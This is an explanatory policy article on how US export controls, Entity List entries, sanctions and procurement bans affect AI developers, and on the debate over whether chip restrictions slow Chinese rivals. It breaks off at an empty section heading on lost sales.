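# Export restrictions and entity listings as constraints on AI developers' release pace

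## How export restrictions and blacklists reach an AI developer

Export restrictions require a government license before certain goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or persons. Entity listings apply such a requirement to named organizations. The United States has long used both against firms it considers a security risk. Since October 2022 it has added a set of these measures aimed at artificial intelligence, mainly at the advanced chips developers use to train and run AI models. Most of them concern Chinese developers, but in 2026 the US government also used related powers against American ones.

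Governments adopt export restrictions and blacklists partly to delay or weaken a rival's AI. Analysts disagree about whether this works, partly because some treat all blacklists as the same. Some blacklists cut a company off from its chip supplier, while others stop a government from buying its products but don't restrict its research.

Most of the restrictions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. BIS sets its rules in the Export Administration Regulations, under authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

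### What counts as an export

An export is usually a physical shipment, such as a crate of chips sent from California to Shanghai, but sending software or technical drawings abroad electronically also counts. A reexport is the movement of an item from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Malaysia sends an American server to China. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within a single foreign country. The item remains under American jurisdiction through all of these steps, so a firm in Singapore may need a license from the US government to sell its used AI chips to another company in Singapore.

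A deemed export occurs when a company in the United States discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee. The regulations treat the disclosure as an export to the country where the employee most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Green-card holders and refugees do not count as foreign under this rule. An American chip design company may therefore need a license before an engineer from China on a work visa reads certain design files. The rule covers technical knowledge and human-readable code but not the use of a machine, so the same engineer can run a job on a cluster of controlled chips without this counting as an export of the chips.

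For years the same was true of customers abroad. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A data center could therefore rent out chips to customers in a country where shipping those chips would have required a license. BIS took a similar view of software. Offering a program for download abroad was an export, but letting foreigners use it on an American server was not, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Developers usually offer their most capable models this way, as a service that customers use remotely, so a June 2026 letter requiring a license for access to models from the American developer Anthropic was a sharp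 departure from this position.

BIS narrowed the gap for chips in November 2026. Its new rule mostly leaves the definition of "export" unchanged and regulates whoever supplies the hardware. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides large volumes of compute (processing power for training and running models) to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gave the purpose as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is now the official American term for AI.) The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting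 GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the requirement also covers later changes of use. A data center that buys chips for local customers and later turns them over to Chinese ones may need a license even if it had no part in the original export.

### An Entity List entry, step by step

The Entity List is the BIS list of organizations that nobody may supply with items covered by US export rules without a license. To add an organization, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and its other members are the departments of Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. According to the Bureau's *Commerce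 Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), a majority of the committee can add an organization, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list after the others no longer want it there.

A company may get no warning before it is listed. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and collect comments first, so a listing can take effect on the day it is published. A developer that wants to stock up on chips beforehand has to guess that it might be listed.

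From then on, suppliers bear the legal burden. According to the National Law Review, each entry sets the license requirement, eligibility for exceptions and the review policy. For most entries, the license requirement covers every item under the regulations, including ordinary office computers and software that other Chinese companies can buy freely. Exceptions let an exporter ship without applying for a license, but they are seldom available for listed organizations. The license requirement also applies when the listed organization is only a buyer or an intermediary for somebody else.

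A supplier that still wants to make the sale applies to BIS for a license, and BIS refers the case to the departments of Defense, State and Energy. The regulations allow 90 days for a decision or for referral to the President, but the clock can stop, for example while BIS waits for more information from the applicant. BIS estimates that the paperwork takes about half an hour, but the outcome depends much more on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies start from refusal and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the sale, whereas under case-by-case review they start with no preference. Many entries for Chinese technology companies carry the presumption of denial, so suppliers have little reason to apply.

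Buying from a non-American manufacturer does not necessarily get around the listing. A foreign-made product comes under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts can also be covered if a foreign factory makes it directly from specified US technology or software, or on production equipment that is itself a product of such technology. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on American tools. If a Chinese company designs its own processor and orders it from a manufacturer in Taiwan, the manufacturer may therefore still need a license from BIS to deliver it.

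The rule comes in several versions. BIS wrote one for the telecommunications company Huawei in 2020 and another in October 2022 for a group of Chinese organizations in supercomputing and AI. It uses footnotes on the Entity List to mark the organizations these two versions cover. Another version covers advanced computing chips, whoever the buyer is. BIS kept that version's worldwide reach when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

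Because front companies can also place orders, BIS has put duties on chip factories as well. Under the January 2025 rule, a manufacturer must treat certain advanced chips as restricted unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer, or a trusted party has verified the finished chip's transistor count. In a companion rule, BIS added 16 organizations to the Entity List, including the chip designer Sophgo, which it accused of acting at Beijing's direction to advance China's own production of advanced chips.

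Subsidiaries are currently the weakest point of the system. BIS tried to address them on September 30, 2025, when it published the affiliates rule. The rule would automatically extend the restrictions on listed organizations to any entity in which they hold at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Six weeks later, the United States suspended the rule for a year as a result of trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but days earlier BIS filed the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which runs until January 10, 2027. The rule is therefore not in force in December 2026, and its future depends at least partly on the negotiations. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension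 in September and cited efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing.

Meanwhile, an older test applies, under which restrictions cover the organization that BIS has named and any part of it that is not "legally distinct", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). They therefore cover a branch office but not a separately incorporated subsidiary. However, if the subsidiary acts as a front or agent for its listed parent, a supplier that sells to it has probably broken the law. BIS urges exporters who know of the subsidiary's link to the parent to check where the goods will end up.

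If the affiliates rule does return, it will reach further down a corporate group than the word "majority" suggests, because ownership is counted afresh at each level. In Kharon's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent. Together they hold 50 percent, so Company C is restricted. Company C owns half of Company D, so Company D is restricted too, although the two listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25 percent. The unlisted parent of a listed firm would still be free to buy. The rule also depends on ownership, not control, so it would not cover a company that a listed firm runs with a 40 percent stake, though suppliers would have to look at that company more closely.

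The suspension matters less than it might for AI developers renting large amounts of computing power, because the November 2026 data-center rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule therefore applies to a Chinese developer's overseas subsidiary whether or not anyone in the group is on the Entity List. The suspension leaves a wider gap for the many other things a developer buys.

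The power that BIS uses for these restrictions covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers to a listed organization, but not purchases from it. An Entity List entry therefore does not by itself forbid anyone to use a listed developer's products. An American business may pay for the services of Zhipu, a Beijing developer that BIS listed in January 2025, or download a Zhipu model and run it on its own computers. The business has to take some care about what it sends to Zhipu, because giving controlled technology or source code to a listed developer is itself an export.

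### The other measures

Several other instruments restrict the use of a company's products, restrict its finances, or restrict chips without naming any company. News reports often call all of them "blacklisting" or "sanctions".

| Measure | Who imposes it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide chip rules | BIS | Unlicensed supply of advanced chips to China and certain other countries and, since November 2026, to data centers that provide large volumes of compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country | Less powerful chips; smaller volumes of rented compute |
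| Is-informed letter | BIS | Stated transactions by the one company that receives the letter, unless it gets a license | The same transactions by companies without a letter |
| List of Chinese military companies | Defense Department | Defense contracts with the listed company | Its chip purchases; its sales to private customers |
| Federal procurement ban | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, each for its own part of government | Purchase and use of the company's products by the agencies concerned | Private use; supply of goods to the company |
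| Trade-secret sanctions | State Department, with the Treasury keeping the list | Nearly all dealings between Americans and the company; access to its property in the United States | Import of goods from it |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Defense Department | Use of the supplier in defense work, wholly or in part | Ordinary commercial sales |

The chip rules are the broadest of these because they apply to companies regardless of their conduct. BIS widened them again on November 19, 2026. Besides the data-center requirement, it required licenses for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American parent companies are excluded.

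An is-informed letter is a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for stated transactions. These letters appeal to the government because they are quick. In August 2022, about six weeks before publishing a rule on the subject, BIS used one to stop Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, from sending its best processors to China without a license. Outsiders learn of such a letter only if the recipient or the government discloses it, so its effects are hard to date.

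In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu, both major AI developers, on its list of Chinese military companies. Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to list companies that operate in the United States and, in the Pentagon's judgment, support the merging of China's military and civilian industry. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026), a report for the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, describes the list as an increasingly effective way to restrict access to American capital, technology and government contracts. The legal effect is narrower. Congress has barred the Defense Department from contracting with listed companies starting June 30, 2026, and from buying their goods and services through intermediaries starting a year later. The list does not require Nvidia or anyone else to stop supplying Alibaba. Any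 wider effect comes from investors and business partners who read the listing as a warning. The Pentagon can also remove companies from the list, and it removed ten entities in the same notice that added Alibaba and Baidu.

The procurement ban announced in October 2026 concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone may download. It is based on a 2018 law that set up a council to review suppliers to the federal government. Once the council makes a recommendation, three agencies can act on it for different parts of the government (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security, which handles civilian agencies, signed its order on July 24, 2026 but did not make it public until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026).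 A study that looks for a drop in demand for DeepSeek only after October would therefore start three months late.

The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products, though exceptions are possible. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) highlights a clause that extends the ban to third-party products that contractors have built using DeepSeek. That clause matters more to a developer of downloadable models than the loss of direct sales, since much of its influence comes through other people's software. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry protested against an order to stop using AI from "Chinese companies" in general, but the DHS order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. It also exempts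 national security systems.

On October 19, the day before that notice appeared, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. The other four companies were the incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and three entities tied to the incubator, as the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

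These sanctions are much harsher than an Entity List entry. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the Treasury's entry for one MiraclePlus fund, which freezes all of the fund's property under American jurisdiction, prohibits all transactions with it except the import of goods, and limits loans from American banks. Americans may subscribe to the services of a developer on the Entity List, but they would need a license to pay a company under these sanctions for an online service. So far the government has imposed them on five targets, a start-up and its backers, none of which is a leading model developer.

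A supply-chain risk designation is a defense finding that a supplier is a security risk, and the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic in 2026. The designation legally concerns defense work, but contractors may go beyond that as a precaution. Before any formal exclusion order existed, JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised them to inventory their use of Anthropic's technology in both commercial operations and federal contracts.

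### Where a delay can arise between research and release

Work on a new model begins with many small training runs in which researchers test changes to the model's design or training data. Most of these experiments yield nothing useful. They need a great deal of compute, so the chip rules, letters to chip suppliers and an Entity List entry can all slow them down. The effect is very hard to observe because no developer announces the experiments it did not run. Sanctions like those imposed on Zhisuan can do damage even earlier by driving away investors who would have paid for the chips. Deemed-export rules can also delay experiments at American firms if a foreign researcher has to wait for a license to see controlled technology.

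The developer then commits to one large training run, which lasts weeks or months, followed by further training that teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A run that needs C chip-hours takes about C/N hours on N chips, so a run of 10 million chip-hours takes around 42 days on 10,000 chips and 83 days on 5,000. A developer that has lost half its chips can avoid this delay by training a smaller model, finding a method that needs less computation, or renting the missing capacity abroad where the rules still allow it. A restriction can therefore reduce the quality of a model without delaying its release.

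A developer can also switch to a different make of chip, but that causes delays too. Engineers have to rewrite and retest software tuned for the old hardware, and a large run on unfamiliar machines is more likely to fail partway through.

The developer then tests the model to measure what it can do and to look for dangerous or unreliable behavior. Testing takes much less compute than training, so chip restrictions seldom delay it for long. Delays at this stage are more likely to come from a government that wants to examine the model before its public release.

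Serving users is the last step, and it takes more compute as the number of customers grows. A developer short of chips may open a finished model to only a few people, cap their use or charge more. It can avoid much of this by publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and letting others run the model on their own machines. A license requirement for access to a finished model also takes effect at this step. The delay it causes is the only kind that outsiders can measure directly, because the model is ready and only the permission is missing.

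The Pentagon's list, the procurement bans and the supply-chain designation all act on customers, so they don't legally restrict the earlier steps. Ordering civilian agencies to delete DeepSeek from their computers does not take away any of the company's chips. The order can slow DeepSeek's next model only by reducing the money or partners available for building it, and that reduction may be small for a developer that earns little from the US government.

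## The case that restrictions slow rival developers

The argument that restrictions slow a rival is mostly about chips and the compute they provide. Its defenders start from four premises: that a developer's progress depends on how much compute it has, that the United States can limit how much a rival gets, that better methods don't make up for having less, and that an early lead grows once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Some also argue, on safety grounds, that a long lead allows the leading developers to slow down.

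The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly concerned with what a strong model could do for a foreign military. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November rule on rented compute, lists the uses the agency fears, including more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS wants to make it harder for companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media because it sees no comparable threat in them. By that standard, the rule succeeds if Chinese developers train weaker models, whether or not their releases are delayed.

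The fullest public statements of the case come from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions. It competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). That interest is a good reason to check the company's figures, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

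### Compute as the bottleneck

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones in some respects at a lower cost, and some commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, starting from scaling laws, the finding that larger training runs give steadily better results. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. Each further 20-point gain requires a run ten times as large, so a developer short of chips falls behind even if its engineers are just as good.

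Developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that most past gains in AI performance came from using more compute, and that talent, data and new algorithms are useless to a developer without enough chips to use them.

Several Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to next-generation research. Anthropic also quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company as calling the effect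 of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

Defenders of the controls give these statements a lot of weight because the speakers build the models and know what holds them back. Anthropic contrasts these speakers with Chinese officials and state media, who it says are the main voices in China calling the controls futile. But executives have a reason to stress the shortage if they want Washington to allow more chip sales or have to explain to investors why an American model is better. Lin's account is more informative than a general complaint because it identifies research on future models as the work that suffers.

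A shortage of chips can also result partly from a lack of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute constraints on Chinese developers, especially start-ups, to export controls combined with limited capital. Anthropic likewise says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. If a start-up could not have afforded the chips anyway, lifting the controls would help it less than a simple comparison of chip stocks suggests. Liang's remark about money answers this objection for DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, but not for poorer companies.

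Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic prefers to judge the controls by where China would be without them. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued that China would be in a much tighter race with the United States if it had the chips as well as its present talent and energy. This is the right comparison because a restricted developer can make rapid progress and still be slower than it would otherwise have been. But nobody can observe the alternative, so any estimate of the controls' effect depends on how much of the chip shortage they caused.

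### American control over the supply

Chhabra (2025) told US senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The US government can do little about China's engineers, electricity or data, but it can restrict chips because the leading ones come from a small group of companies in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic's list includes the designers Nvidia and AMD, the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

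China has its own chip industry, but Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The comparison omits other Chinese chipmakers, but it also omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chinese factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and they struggle to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Anthropic responds to fears that the controls will drive China toward self-sufficiency by arguing that Beijing was spending heavily on that goal years before the controls began.

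Smuggling is a more immediate problem. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) supports the aim of protecting the American lead but acknowledges that smuggled chips have eroded it. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that the most advanced AI would take millions of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some sold legally and some probably smuggled, and Amodei did not believe the controls were ever meant to stop purchases of that size.

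Events since then have partly supported this. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That single alleged scheme was well above $1 billion, although the authorities did detect it. The scale argument also did not address renting. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This requires no smuggling, and before November 2026 it required no license. The United States therefore has strong control over the hardware, but until recently its rules used only part of that control.

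### Efficient methods and the better-supplied side

Many people took DeepSeek's success as a sign that clever engineering could replace chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with limited resources were finding more efficient ways to use them.

Amodei agreed that DeepSeek's innovations were genuine but denied that they changed the competition. Developers regularly find what he calls compute multipliers, improvements that let a given amount of compute achieve more. With a multiplier of two, a result that took $10 million takes $5 million. He estimated that such improvements together cut the cost of a given level of performance to about a quarter each year, and said that companies spend the savings on training better models. If a rival with ten times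 the budget adopts the same multiplier, both developers improve and the rival keeps its tenfold advantage in effective compute.

He also argued that DeepSeek's costs were normal. He estimated that the trend of falling costs alone would have made a model equal to the previous year's leading American ones three to four times cheaper by early 2025. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, was weaker than those models by a factor of perhaps two on the scaling curve, so a training cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. DeepSeek was also not especially short of chips, since its reported stock was within two or three times that of the major American developers.

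If DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its American rivals, as Amodei wrote, then its progress shows neither that the controls failed nor that they worked. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint six months earlier. But Amodei expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters.

A rough calculation shows how a chip shortage translates into a delay. A developer's effective compute is its compute budget multiplied by its efficiency. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year on both sides, a developer with 1/*R* of the leader's budget will reach the leader's present level after log *R* / log *g* years. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts one leading American developer's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. If efficiency improves fourfold a year and budgets stay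 constant, the delay is about 11 months. If both budgets also triple each year, effective compute grows twelvefold and the delay shrinks to six months.

So even if the controls are working, a large chip shortage can produce a gap of only several months. At the faster rate of growth, a full year's delay requires a twelvefold advantage in compute. By the same calculation, a constant shortage produces a constant delay, so defenders who expect the gap to widen must assume that the difference in compute will grow or that some other mechanism favors the leader.

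The premise's weak point is that improvements spread between developers. Anthropic calls algorithmic progress "both a function and a multiplier of compute" because researchers find new methods by running many experiments, so the side with more compute should find more of them. But discoveries also reach the other side through publications and departing employees. Chinese developers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs, and Anthropic accuses them of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. It treats distillation as a loophole to close, and argues that tighter chip controls would help because distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute.

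### A lead that compounds

The other mechanism is AI research done by AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the Biden administration's controls partly reflected a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. In 2025, Amodei made the weaker claim that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful systems for a time. Because those systems could help build better ones, he said, the temporary lead might become durable.

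More compute lets a developer run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, but research does not speed up in proportion because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack suggests that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of the advantage, when both sides have equally capable models. That is still a large difference if it lasts, because the faster developer does nearly two years of its rival's research in one.

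Chip controls alone would not stop China from stealing weights, copying algorithmic secrets or distilling American models, and Parrack warns that the American lead is largely illusory if China can do these things. He says that the leading developers are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese developers can also use American models to help with their own research, which chip controls alone would not prevent either.

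Critics also doubt the timing. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* asks why the decisive period moved from 2026–2027 in Amodei's 2025 essay to 2028 in Anthropic's paper. The gap is smaller than it looks because the paper expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Still, if the deadline keeps moving, China has more time to build its own chip industry, and a US lead that depends on China needing foreign chips is worth less.

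In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what a lead in models is worth. A country might have the best model while its rival has more factories, more robots or better cyber defenses. Bauschard also cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American interests if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. These objections concern the benefits and dangers of a lead, so they don't show that restrictions fail to create one.

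### Room to slow down

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says a secure lead would ease that pressure. It also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, and that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) assumes that restrictions slow rival developers. It calls on developers to slow the improvement of their models, and argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But as Bauschard reports, Amodei also held that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or Chinese projects could overtake them. He therefore asked Washington to deny China advanced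 chips and chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling and remote access.

Anthropic's estimates of the American lead explain why Amodei linked the two requests. In May the company said the lead was "at least several months", which is too short to allow a delay of a year or two. It also predicted that tighter controls and action against distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) linked the requests again in November, calling for cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei backed three chip bills and argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

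Parrack reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the lead in months. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, so American developers could cut their research spending and still keep up. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent, which would hardly affect the race.

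A lead allows developers to slow down but does not make them do so. American companies also race against one another, and chip controls on China do not reduce that competition. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that the industry had not agreed on a standard for slower development and that President Trump had shown no interest in one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The slowdown could therefore protect the company's position, whatever Amodei's motives.

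China's cooperation is harder still to obtain. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei wanted Beijing's help while trying to hold China back. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes threatening trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal. Salib would thus bargain with restrictions, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place during the talks. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit.

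### Expected effects on release dates and the gap

On these premises, restrictions should lengthen the time between an American model and the first Chinese model that matches it. A restricted developer may still release models just as often, since it can train smaller ones. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, China does not match that year's leading American models until 2029 or 2030. The company expects a gap of only a few months without tighter controls and action against distillation.

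If the controls slow rivals and American developers use their secure lead to spend longer on testing, the controls could delay American releases too. A researcher who measured only how quickly each country released its models might then wrongly conclude that the controls had failed.

While the loopholes remain open, Anthropic's two scenarios make it difficult to test whether restrictions slow rival developers, because defenders of that view can attribute a small gap between Chinese and American models to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The November 2026 rule offers a better test. If it substantially cuts Chinese developers' access to rented compute, and a year or two later they still match American models within a few months without heavy distillation, the claim that compute is the bottleneck will be hard to defend.

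## The case that restrictions backfire or miss their target

Critics of the restrictions, who rarely deny that compute matters, argue that cutting off a rival's chip supply builds up the rival's own chip industry, makes the country imposing the controls lose sales and goodwill, and pushes the rival's engineers to use compute more efficiently. These three claims rest on different evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

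Few critics want unlimited sales. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that American developers should get the best chips first and always have more of them. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that "the leading American semiconductor should not go to China", according to Tom's Hardware. The dispute is mostly about whether China should get older or weaker chips, and how freely the rest of the world should get good ones.

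### A protected market for Chinese chips

A company that cannot buy an American chip has to buy a local one, even if it is worse. The local chipmaker then has money for its next design, and its customers' engineers find the faults and write the missing software. In time its chips may be good enough to sell abroad. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. By October he put it at zero, according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to* (2025).

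Huang's version of the argument centers on software, because switching to another make of chip is slow. Huang told Patel that half the world's AI developers are in China. If they build on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, the models they publish will run best on Huawei's hardware, and customers in the Middle East or the global south will have a reason to buy it.

Sacks used the same reasoning to defend sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier American rules. He said in July 2025 that resuming these sales would blunt Huawei's efforts to gain global market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). But the H20 takes customers from Huawei only if it is a better buy than Huawei's chips, and in that case it also gives Chinese developers such as DeepSeek better or cheaper computing. Whether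 the sales are worthwhile depends on how many years Huawei would have needed to fill the gap without the H20 and how much those years matter.

Nvidia's lost market share does not by itself show that protection from American competition has created a Chinese substitute. If Chinese companies buy 95 American chips and 5 local ones, and a ban then removes the American chips, the local share rises to 100 percent even if local factories still make only 5 chips. To show that a substitute exists, Huang would also need figures for the number and quality of the Chinese chips.

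The argument would also be weaker if Chinese companies didn't buy American chips even when Washington allowed it, because something other than American restrictions would then be protecting the local market. Something like this happened in 2026. In January the United States began to consider sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, case by case, and later approved ten Chinese buyers. Beijing then restricted imports. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November without Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), says that Beijing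 prefers to build up demand for its own chip industry.

Huang's side can answer that Beijing turned the chips away because earlier controls had led it to avoid depending on them. If so, the argument is less useful as a guide to policy. The controls may have been a mistake in 2022, but if Beijing has already made up its mind, lifting them now would not win the market back. Anthropic denies that the controls caused Beijing's decision, since Beijing's chip spending predates them.

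An earlier case provides better evidence. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of the "China Rule", a 2007 tightening of American export controls. The study found that imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, and that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. This supports the argument that restrictions spur domestic development, though research spending and patents measure effort and don't show that a firm has matched the foreign product. Stout concludes that export controls buy time at best. Many supporters of chip controls could accept that, because they think the next few years matter most.

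Patel also objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built competitors. He added that American developers run their models on several makes of chip, so using Nvidia's chips doesn't tie a developer to Nvidia permanently. Huang replied that customers can change cars much more easily than computing platforms, and that the models run less well on other companies' chips.

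Huang also argued that the controls miss their target because China already has enough compute. He said Chinese factories can make chips roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers trained most of today's models, and that China has enough spare electricity to run many more chips. Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of the H200's performance, so a buyer would need two or three to replace one H200. Using more chips works only if the factories can make enough of them, and Patel cited estimates that China produces a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

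Huang also thinks that dangerous capabilities require a certain amount of compute and that China has passed it, whereas Patel thinks that every additional chip helps because it allows a better model or more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang wants to claim both that China has all the chips it needs and that Nvidia's chips are far better. Both claims can be true, but together they make it hard to argue that selling China the better chips would have little effect on its models.

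### Lost sales, research money and trust

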